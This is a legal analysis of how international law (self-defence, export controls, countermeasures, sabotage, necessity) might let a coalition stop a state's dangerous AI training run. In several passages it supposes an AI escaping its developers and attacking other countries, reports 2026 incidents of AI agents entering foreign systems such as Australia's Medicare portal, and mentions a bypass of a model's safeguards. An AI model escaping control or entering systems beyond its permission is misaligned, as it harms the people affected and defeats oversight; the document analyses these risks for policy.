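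The same fear could make the United States a target. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe threat. It suggests that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A credible assurance would also weaken any claim that the United States was committed to an attack.

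MIRI worries most about a different danger, loss of control. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues that the security order assumes people control the most dangerous weapons, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. If such a system escaped from R and attacked other countries, R's own population might be among the first victims. R would not have ordered the attack and would probably be trying to stop it.

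*Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) gives the coalition its best legal support. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argues that a state can break Article 2(4) even when nobody intended the forcible harm its AI does. He would hold the state responsible if it caused the harm and a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen it. Most writers on the subject think that a use of force requires intention.

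Buchan's argument relies partly on how governments have reacted to mistakes. In 1999 an American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China called the bombing a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". Other scholars draw the opposite conclusion, because China did not expressly accuse the United States of an unlawful use of force. Buchan finds firmer support in recent statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected, and the African Union refers to expected effects.

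Buchan applies the idea to software that a state sends to secretly copy data from another country's networks. The software learns to attack and shuts the networks down, although nobody gave it that ability. He thinks the state should be responsible if it launched the software without reasonable confidence in how it would behave. On this view, if R released a model whose behaviour it could not predict and the model crippled hospitals abroad, R would have used force even though R meant no harm. R could hardly call the danger unforeseeable when the heads of leading AI companies had publicly warned of it.

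This gives supporters a way to build their case without a hostile government:

1. R would be responsible for an armed attack if its AI foreseeably caused massive harm abroad.
2. A state may defend itself against an imminent armed attack.
3. R's training run is about to produce an AI that will cause such harm.

The first step takes Buchan's argument further than he does. He writes about Article 2(4), while self-defence requires an armed attack, which is a graver kind of force. He notes that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts reasonably foreseeable effects when deciding whether a cyber operation is grave enough to be an armed attack. But in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice gave weight to intention. The United States had treated a missile strike on one ship and mine damage to another as attacks by Iran. The Court rejected the American claim of self-defence, observing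 among other things that nobody had shown that the missile or the mines were aimed specifically at the United States. Intention could matter here too, because an escaped AI might harm everyone without R having aimed it at anyone.

Buchan's reasoning also depends on harm that has already occurred. He does not regard merely placing attack software in another state's networks as a use of force, although it might be an unlawful threat. Training a model at home is even further from force. His examples mostly involve systems that a state has sent abroad, whereas R has sent nothing. The closest to R's case is a cyber weapon that a state plants in a foreign nuclear facility and a technician accidentally releases onto the internet. Buchan would hold the state responsible for the damage in other countries because the escape was foreseeable. The same reasoning could cover a model that escaped from R's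 laboratory, but only once it had done damage.

The second step has respectable support, within the limits already described. The third is a factual claim for which the coalition has little evidence. It does not know what R is training, and even R's engineers might be unable to predict what the model will do.

If an escaped AI had begun to kill people abroad, the coalition would have a much better claim to self-defence. But bombing R's data centre might no longer help, because the AI could be running elsewhere. Force is lawful only if it is necessary to stop the attack, so the coalition would have to show that bombing the data centre would still help to stop it.

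### Private laboratories and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

If a company in R, rather than the government, is training the model, the coalition might turn to a doctrine that states have developed against armed groups. Under it, a state may use force in self-defence against a group on another country's territory if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. In September 2014 the United States gave this reason for attacking the Islamic State group in Syria without Syria's consent. The *Caroline* itself was a private boat that supplied private fighters, and the British seized it on the American side of the border.

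The doctrine remains disputed. *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a Center for International Policy critique of the current US administration's use of force, describes both the doctrine and preventive self-defence as legally contested. The International Court of Justice, in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another. A year later, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the court declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces also trigger the right of self-defence.

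If the doctrine is sound, R may well count as unwilling, because it could shut the laboratory down and has chosen not to. Under Bethlehem's principles, if a host state refuses a reasonable and effective plan against the threat, its refusal can support the conclusion that it is harbouring the group. The coalition could offer R such a plan, starting with inspections.

But the doctrine only removes the need for R's consent. The coalition would still have to show that the laboratory was responsible for an actual or imminent armed attack. Islamic State had seized territory in Iraq and was fighting the Iraqi government, which had asked for American help. An AI company in R is presumably trying to make money, and the doctrine was not designed for companies whose carelessness may endanger people abroad.

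Supporters could go further and treat the AI itself as the armed group. A system that had escaped its developers and was attacking other countries would resemble a militia that its host state couldn't control. R would be the state unable to stop it, and the coalition would no longer need to prove that R had attacked anyone. No court has accepted software as an attacker, and lawyers still dispute whether the ban on force applies even to non-state groups made up of humans. Still, this argument fits an AI that has already escaped better than the claim that R has gone to war by accident does. To apply it to an ordinary training run, the coalition would have to predict that the system would become an attacker and that R would be unable to contain it.

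### When the first blow may be the last

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. Without either, the United States could not respond in self-defence, although they thought that some carefully limited cyber sabotage might be lawful on other grounds.

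Corn and Jensen wrote about strategic competition, in which the United States feared losing its economic and military lead. They did not consider a project that might destroy both countries, and their phrase "extremely unlikely" allows for exceptions. But their conclusion applies to what the coalition knows of R's project, because a rival's progress in AI is not in itself an attack.

Supporters reply that a fixed idea of imminence suits wars in which the victim can survive the first blow. A country that has lost a battle can rearm and call on allies. Even under nuclear threat, a government can wait for some warning, because submarines and hardened silos let it retaliate and its enemy knows this. A superintelligence might leave nobody able to retaliate, and its developers might be unable to call it back. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares a non-signatory creating even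 one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that assumption, a rule that made states wait until an attack was visible would not protect them from a superintelligence, though it could still protect them from lesser dangers.

Supporters can also point to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use such weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake. That suggests that a threat to survival can make even the strictest rules uncertain. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use in self-defence. It did not hold that a threat to survival was an armed attack, and in *Armed Activities* it later said that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms.

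The supporters' reply is persuasive about the danger of waiting, but it does not show that R's project is the one that would be fatal. The coalition's case could be stronger if a whistleblower showed that R's model was already breaking into foreign power grids, that its developers had lost control of it, and that R refused to turn off the data centre running it. The coalition would then no longer be relying on a forecast. It could point to harm in progress, a shrinking chance to stop it, and a government unwilling to act, though governments might still disagree about who the attacker was.

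In version two of the case, R could answer a strike with nuclear weapons, so the strike might kill millions of people even if it destroyed the data centre. The coalition would have to weigh that risk in judging whether the strike was proportionate. Yudkowsky wrote in his *TIME* article that nuclear-armed allies should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His position makes sense if a completed run would probably kill everyone. A coalition that put the chance at one per cent would find it much harder to show that bombing a nuclear power was proportionate.

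## The view that measures short of force are lawful and enough

Supporters of peaceful pressure hope to avoid choosing between bombing R and letting it finish. They argue that R depends on foreign companies for most of what is in its data centre, and that governments can stop those companies from supplying it. If that fails, the coalition may be able to suspend some of its own obligations to R as a countermeasure, or interfere secretly with R's computers. The law largely allows governments to refuse to trade, but countermeasures require proof that R has broken a duty, and governments disagree about whether covert sabotage is ever lawful.

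### Refusing to sell R chips

Refusing to trade with R is retorsion, the second step on the ladder, and does not depend on any wrongdoing by R.

R would find it much harder to replace AI chips than steel, which a buyer refused by one country can usually get from another. According to the notes published with the companion treaty on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's agreement, adds that two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

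A handful of governments could therefore impose an effective embargo. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all refused to supply R, it would have to turn to smugglers or to China, which is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain but making slow progress. The embargo could exempt phone chips, which some of the same factories make, because regulators can recognise AI chips by their large memory and specialised components for matrix multiplication.

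The companion treaty is more cautious about factory equipment than about chips, on the grounds that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, use the equipment to build a chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the treaty would get neither chips nor equipment.

The embargo would do little about the 100,000 chips R already has. The MIRI team points out that chips break down and become obsolete, so a non-party's stock should shrink over time, but that takes years, far longer than R needs for its training run. An embargo works much better against a state that is still planning its data centre.

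### How US rules apply to chips from other countries

The United States can already restrict sales by many foreign chipmakers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies US export controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, as its *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains. Whether a rule applies generally depends on the product, the technology or equipment used to make it, and the recipient. A Taiwanese factory that used American equipment might need a US licence to ship a chip to R, even if the chip contained no American parts.

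*United States Announces Export Controls*, an article about the restrictions that Washington placed on China in October 2022, found that every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States, which is why the rule matters so much for AI. The rule can also cover much simpler goods. In 2023 the storage company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over ordinary commercial hard drives that it had sold to Huawei, a Chinese company on a US blacklist. The rule applied because of the equipment Seagate had used to make the drives.

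The main legal objection is that the United States is regulating foreigners' business abroad. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, accepts most of the 2022 controls. The United States may ban exports from its own territory and forbid American engineers to help Chinese chipmakers, because states can regulate their territory and their nationals. For anything else, customary law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Dodge doubts that a technology's American origin is enough.

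Defenders of the rule rely on the protective principle, which lets a state regulate some foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. The principle more plausibly covers chips going to R's data centre than hard drives. Other states' reactions also matter. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, its European allies protested that this was illegal, and it backed down. Dodge notes that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the chip rules.

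A coalition that included those suppliers could avoid the dispute. Taiwan could ban its own chip exports, and the Netherlands could ban its own exports of lithography machines. The American rule would matter only for suppliers outside the coalition.

### Sanctions and rented computers

The coalition could also close its markets and banks to R's companies and refuse visas to their staff. Dodge cites two specialists in international law, Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who concluded that most American measures of this kind "merely amount to the denial of privileges". The MIRI team would add a ban on importing AI services from non-parties, but would also offer states access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses if they join.

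Punishing companies in third countries is harder to justify. The United States prosecuted Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, for allegedly helping Iran recover more than $20 billion in oil and gas revenue. Dodge says the only American connection was that US banks had cleared some of the dollar payments. He considers this too little for jurisdiction, since the payments did not disrupt the American financial system. On his reasoning, the coalition could forbid its own banks to finance R, but could not prosecute an outside bank merely because it had paid R's suppliers in dollars.

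The same distinction applies to the MIRI team's plan to forbid people from helping with banned AI research anywhere. A coalition member could prosecute its own citizens for working in R's laboratory, but it would need another legal basis to prosecute R's citizens.

If R cannot buy chips, it may try to rent them. MIRI's companion treaty would not automatically stop this, because inspectors would monitor any rented chips inside the coalition. Its notes suggest that the parties could also ban non-parties from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

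The United States has recently tightened its rules on renting computing power. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo.

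The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need new authorisation if it starts using its chips to serve these customers. The seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

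The threshold is high for limiting AI training. It equals the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, they would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A company could therefore stay within the American limit and still do a training run that MIRI wants to ban. The coalition would need a lower threshold or a way to check how customers used the chips.

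The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced. The repeal removed a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. American export rules now focus on the chips that R would need, but the government has shown that it can also cut off access to a particular model.

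### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order covering its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required it to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

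The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The government lifted the order on 1 July.

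Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The order is a useful precedent for the coalition because it took effect within hours. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the order showed institutions worldwide that a foreign government could cut off their access overnight, with no chance to appeal.

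But the order only stopped people from using two finished models, and would not have stopped a foreign government from training its own. Losing access might inconvenience R if it relied on American AI to write code or design experiments, but its data centre would keep running. The order was also very blunt, since American customers lost the models along with everyone else.

### Pax Silica

A group of states already cooperates on AI supply chains, although it has no plan to limit AI. The US State Department launched the group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with seven signatories. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The group had grown to 24 members, including the Netherlands, by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Tug-of-War*.

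On 15 November the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits them to protecting sensitive technologies and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted to keep these technologies from "hostile actors" who might gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage.

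The coalition could use the same contacts between export officials, but it would have to persuade them to pursue a different goal. Pax Silica's members want faster growth from AI, and they restrict technology to keep it from rivals. South Korea and Japan were among the ten that signed in San Francisco, but several other important suppliers, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, were not.

Export controls also complicate relations within the group. BIS's November rule, released on the same day as the declaration, imposed new licence requirements on chips going to two signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight also expected immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers. A coalition that controlled chips strictly enough to stop R would probably have to accept similar disputes among its members.

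### Trade law

If R belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), an embargo may break an obligation to R, in which case it would no longer be retorsion. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, prohibits most export bans. Its security exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The exception covers, among other things, trade that supplies a foreign military and action taken during an "emergency in international relations".

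The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in a 2019 dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, holding that a panel may check whether there really is an emergency and whether the state is acting in good faith. The coalition could argue that its standoff with R was an emergency, and its public agreement to limit AI at home would support its good faith. Offering to lift the embargo in return for lower tariffs would weaken that argument. The United States did something similar when it suspended an expansion of its export blacklist as part of a trade bargain with China.

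R would have trouble enforcing a ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a state that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing.

### When the coalition may suspend its obligations

Countermeasures would let the coalition break promises it has made to R, such as by cancelling R's landing rights under an aviation treaty. It might also freeze the reserves of R's central bank, which the law on state immunity would otherwise protect. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often cite them as customary law.

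Article 22 excuses the breach of an obligation if it is a valid countermeasure against a state that has itself broken the law. Under Article 49, the aim must be to make that state comply, and the coalition should, as far as possible, choose measures it can reverse. Article 50 rules out force and violations of fundamental human rights. The measures must be proportionate to the injury (Article 51). Before acting, the coalition must call on R to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although Article 52 lets it skip the announcement and the offer when it needs urgent measures to protect its rights. The coalition must stop once R has complied (Article 53).

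Since R never accepted the training cap, the coalition needs to find a breach of a duty that binds every state. The most promising such duty is the duty to prevent serious harm across borders.

### Has R failed to prevent harm?

The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be proved by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and imposed controls on the smelter.

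The International Court of Justice recognised a more general duty in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, and later courts extended it to other environmental harm. The duty is one of due diligence, so R must take reasonable care but need not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. According to Just Security, an American website on law and security, states "arguably" owe a similar duty when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory.

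The coalition can find more help in a separate set of articles on hazardous activities, which the International Law Commission also adopted in 2001. These include a low probability of disastrous harm among the risks a state must manage. They would require R to assess its project and to notify and consult the states it might affect. If the two sides still disagreed and could not agree within six months on how to settle the dispute, either could request an impartial fact-finding commission.

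That fits R's data centre well, but the articles are not a treaty and not all of them reflect customary law. They cover harm through "physical consequences", such as pollution or a burst dam, so a model that attacked foreign computers might fall outside them unless it caused physical damage. R could also withhold information vital to its national security. If the consultations failed, R could go ahead, provided it took the other states' interests into account.

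Timing is also a problem for the coalition, because under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and R's model has not yet harmed anyone. But R may already have broken the duties to assess and notify. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had violated international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its effect on Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm.

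The coalition's best case for a countermeasure is to argue by analogy that R broke the law when it began a large training run without assessing the danger to other countries. This argument would not achieve much. No court has applied a duty to make such an assessment to AI training, and R could end the breach by carrying out its own assessment and consulting the states at risk, without having to admit inspectors. Proportionality would also be hard to judge, because a missing assessment looks minor but Article 51 also takes account of the rights at stake, which the coalition would say include its citizens' survival. R could also demand the same assessment for any large training run in the coalition's countries.

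### What the 2026 agent incidents add

In several incidents during 2026, AI agents entered foreign computer systems, including the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These incidents make it harder for any government to say that it could not have foreseen such behaviour. Due diligence depends partly on what a state knew or should have known, so a government that licenses similar agents now has to take more care.

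The Medicare incident also involved healthcare, which international law protects more strongly than most services. Just Security lists healthcare among the "inherently governmental functions" that states may not disrupt abroad. A government that sent an agent to disrupt the portal would have broken the law. But a private company's agent does not normally act for the state, so the company's home government would be responsible only if it had failed to take proper care.

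None of this shows that R has broken a duty. Getting into a computer is not the same as causing serious harm, and agents with internet access present a different danger from a model still in training. R can say that its model has never left the data centre. The home states of the developers involved would have more to answer for than R. A public claim by the affected governments that those states had breached a duty of care would help the coalition most.

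### Who may take countermeasures

Even if R has broken a duty, the coalition has to show that its members may respond. The Articles give the right to take countermeasures to the injured state. If R owed the duty to the international community as a whole, Article 48 lets other states demand that R stop the breach. But Article 54 says only that these states may take "lawful measures", and leaves open whether those include countermeasures.

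The Commission chose that wording in 2001 because it found little practice and no agreement. The older case law is unfavourable. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged interference with its neighbours could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by those neighbours, not by the United States.

State practice has grown since then. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, states that Russia had not attacked froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. This looks like a countermeasure by third states, although governments have often avoided calling it one. On cyber operations, Estonia argued in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support a victim, but France rejected the idea that year.

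The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change also supports the coalition somewhat. The Court held that states owe everyone a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. If the same is true of catastrophic AI risks, any state could demand that R take proper care, but it would not follow that any state could freeze R's money.

A better argument may be that the coalition's members are injured themselves. If R's project could harm every country, R should have notified every country, and each could complain that R did not. This argument avoids the dispute over Article 54, but it requires strong evidence that the danger is global.

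### Covert sabotage

Corn and Jensen argue in their Lieber Institute article that international law does not ban cyber sabotage as such, just as it does not ban espionage. An operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. In their view, corrupting China's training data would probably not be a use of force. It might be coercive, and therefore an unlawful intervention, if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice, but they think a carefully limited operation might avoid this.

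Their argument is less useful to the coalition than it seems. The coalition wants to stop R from training a model, or force it to admit inspectors, which comes much closer to dictating R's policy than slowing R down does. As long as R is free to decide what it trains, sabotage for either purpose looks like coercion.

Corn and Jensen also describe a long history of peacetime sabotage. In 1916 German agents blew up war supplies in New York harbour while the United States was still neutral. In the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union obtain sabotaged software, which reportedly caused a pipeline disaster. These cases show that governments carry out sabotage in peacetime, but not that they consider it lawful. States usually keep sabotage secret, and a state that denies an operation is not claiming a right to carry it out.

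Many lawyers think that sabotage can also violate sovereignty, even when it is neither coercive nor forcible. The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treated sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. Most would apply it to operations that physically damage equipment or stop it from working, but they could not agree on lesser effects. Governments are divided as well:

| Government or body | Position on cyber operations below the level of force or coercion |
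|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2018) | No separate rule of sovereignty forbids them |
| US Defense Department (2020) | State practice does not support a general ban on operations without consent |
| France (2019) | A state's cyberattack on French systems violates France's sovereignty |
| African Union (2024) | Any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory is unlawful |

A coalition that included both Britain and France would therefore disagree about the legality of its own operation. If France is right, the coalition would have to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, which would again require a breach by R. Secrecy would make this harder to justify, because countermeasures normally require warning. Countermeasures should also be reversible where possible. The coalition could perhaps pause a training run and let it resume later, but it could not undo the destruction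 of R's only copy of a model.

### The legal debate over Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for sabotaging a research programme. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) reports that its experts agreed it was a use of force, and that some thought it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

Governments have been much more cautious. Corn and Jensen note that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force, and no state has taken responsibility for it. Iran may not have wanted to admit weakness, and Israel's allies had little wish to criticise it, so this silence may not mean that states tolerate such operations, as some readers think it does.

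A cyber operation that burned out R's chips would resemble Stuxnet, and the coalition would have to defend it as force. One that spoiled a training run without damaging equipment would probably not count as force, but the law is not settled. The Netherlands has said that a cyber operation with very serious economic effects might count.

Stuxnet would also have been easier to justify than sabotage of R. Before the world learned of the worm, the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and Iran had refused. R has not defied any such order.

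### Stopping ships

The coalition could try to intercept chips being smuggled to R. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in 2003, has organised similar cooperation against weapons of mass destruction. More than 100 states support it. They agree to search suspicious cargo in their own ports and to consider letting other members board their ships, but the initiative gives no state a new right to board a foreign ship.

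The stopping of the *So San* in December 2002 shows why consent matters. Spanish forces stopped the ship, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. They were entitled to board because it showed no flag, but the United States then let the missiles through because no law prohibited Yemen from buying them. R's purchase of chips would raise the same problem.

Interception can work well with consent. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. The United States has since signed boarding agreements with several countries that register large numbers of merchant ships, including Liberia and Panama. If either of these two does not answer a boarding request within two hours, the United States may treat that as permission to board.

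The coalition could make similar agreements for AI chips, but R would have no reason to sign one, so its ships would be safe from boarding on the high seas. Chips are also light and valuable enough to go by air, so the coalition's best chance of stopping them would be to search for them at an airport in a member country.

### Is pressure too slow?

The most obvious objection is that R could finish while the coalition is still applying pressure. Critics also fear that export controls lead states to do without foreign suppliers. Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* argues that American restrictions have pushed China to find other sources and speed up its own innovation. It adds that foreign companies can escape the US rules by removing American components from their supply chains.

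In the 1990s the United States restricted software exports by classifying strong encryption as a munition, so many foreign customers could buy only weakened versions of American products. Abdillahi explains that the controls broke down because of open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand.

The June order may have had a similar effect. AI Central reports that Chinese models rose from about 11 per cent of US companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, before February 2026 to more than 30 per cent, with a peak of 46 per cent. One American start-up, Lindy, moved all its work to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the suspension. The order gave companies another reason to switch, but the figures do not show how much of the rise it caused, because the comparison starts four months before the order and the Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per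 cent less than the best American ones.

The MIRI team replies that chips are much harder to copy than software. It thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI chips if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the coalition. It admits that better algorithms could eventually make up for a lack of chips, but expects this to take a state with little computing power many years. Even if R eventually became self-sufficient, the coalition could use those years to make AI safer or to persuade R to join.

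The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because severe sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. The team does not rely on pressure alone, since its draft agreement also allows Protective Actions.

The reply also depends on the main chip powers being in the coalition. If R is the United States, the coalition would be trying to embargo the country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, and it could retaliate by cutting off the coalition's supply. If R is China, an embargo could slow its progress, but China would still have its own chip industry.

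Against a small state, timing matters more. If the coalition acted while R was still ordering its chips, it might prevent the data centre from ever opening without breaking any rule. Once R had installed all 100,000 chips, even years of isolation might not stop a training run that takes a month.

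## The view that an unlawful act can be excused or legitimate

Once R's training run has begun, the coalition may have no lawful way to stop it in time. If the coalition breaks the law to stop it, it could defend the act afterwards in two ways. It might argue that international law excuses the act because of an emergency, or it might admit that the act was unlawful and argue that it was still right. Lawyers can test the emergency defense against fixed conditions, while the second defense depends on moral argument and on how many other governments accept it.

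### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity attracts a coalition because, unlike a countermeasure, it requires no wrongdoing by R. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets most of the conditions, and the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001) explains them clause by clause. The coalition would have to show that:

- it acted to protect an essential interest;
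- a grave and imminent peril threatened that interest;
- breaking its obligation was the only way to protect it;
- the breach did not seriously harm an essential interest of R or of the international community as a whole;
- the coalition had not contributed to the emergency;
- the rule it broke does not itself rule out the plea.

Article 26 adds that nothing can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

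The conditions are strict because governments have abused the plea. When Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its Chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law". Some lawyers came to doubt that the excuse existed, and an arbitral tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* case (1990) called the Commission's draft on it "controversial". The International Court of Justice settled most of that doubt in 1997, in a dispute about dams on the Danube. It accepted necessity as part of customary law, but only in exceptional cases. It also held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

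### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, to produce electricity, improve shipping and prevent floods. In May 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros and later abandoned its share of the project. It feared that the dam there would endanger Budapest's drinking water and that the works upstream, around Gabčíkovo, would damage groundwater and wildlife. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, replied that Hungary had exaggerated the dangers and that engineers could have dealt with most of them.

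The Court readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary. An interest can be essential even if the state's existence does not depend on it, so the coalition could easily meet this condition by citing the survival of its people.

Hungary failed to establish the peril that a plea of necessity requires. Both sides had filed extensive scientific evidence, but the Court found that it did not need to choose between them because the dangers were uncertain even on Hungary's account. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would take at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The Court held that a state cannot plead necessity merely because it fears a possible peril. It added that a distant peril can still count as imminent if the harm is shown to be "certain and inevitable".

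In his dissenting opinion in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, Herczegh (1997) thought the Court had been too cautious. He agreed that judges could not settle questions of biology or hydrology, but argued that they should have ruled on the legal consequences of facts that one side alleged and the other admitted or did not address. A coalition could use this approach in a case about AI by relying on facts that R does not deny. But R might admit to owning 100,000 chips and training a large model without admitting anything that proves a catastrophe is coming.

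### Is the danger from AI certain enough?

MIRI's position would come close to meeting the Court's test for distant perils. If superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, the harm is inevitable once someone builds it. But the coalition would also have to show that R's training run would produce a superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers say nobody knows how much training that would take.

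Most AI researchers do not share MIRI's confidence either. In the survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, which is far from "certain and inevitable". If the test for distant perils applies, the coalition does not meet it.

The coalition has two better arguments. First, it can argue that the danger from R is near, because the run will finish within a month. It would then not have to show that the harm is inevitable, though it would still need evidence to establish the peril. Second, it can point out that the Commission's *State responsibility* accepts that informed experts may differ about how grave or imminent a peril is. Some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

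The coalition could plausibly argue that it needs to prove only that the risk is real, and that a one in ten risk to everyone alive is grave enough. The Court observed that the word "peril" evokes the idea of risk. If engineers told a government that a dam just across its border had a one in ten chance of bursting next month, few people would expect the government to wait for certainty.

But engineers would base an estimate for a dam on measurements of that dam and experience with others, whereas no researcher in the survey had tested R's model. Hungary failed partly because it lacked measurements of the danger it feared. To do better, the coalition would need more than general warnings about AI. It would need evidence about R's project, such as internal tests showing that the model had tried to escape its developers' control, which a whistleblower might supply.

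### Acting too early or too late

The requirement that there be no other way is hard to meet for much of R's project. *State responsibility* excludes the plea when lawful alternatives exist, including cooperation through international organisations, even if they cost more or are less convenient. The Court pointed out that Hungary could have put gravel into the river below the dam and purified the water for Budapest. Negotiations to revise the dam project were also under way.

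The coalition therefore cannot plead necessity while R is still ordering chips and an embargo could stop the project. Once the training run has started, lawful pressure may be too slow, but the plea then helps only if the coalition can interrupt the run without using force.

A coalition's plea of necessity may also depend on whether its members helped create the danger. The Court said that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the peril had been real, because it had helped to bring it about. Hungary had agreed to the project in 1977 after many scientific studies, and in February 1989, three months before suspending the work, it had signed an agreement to speed it up.

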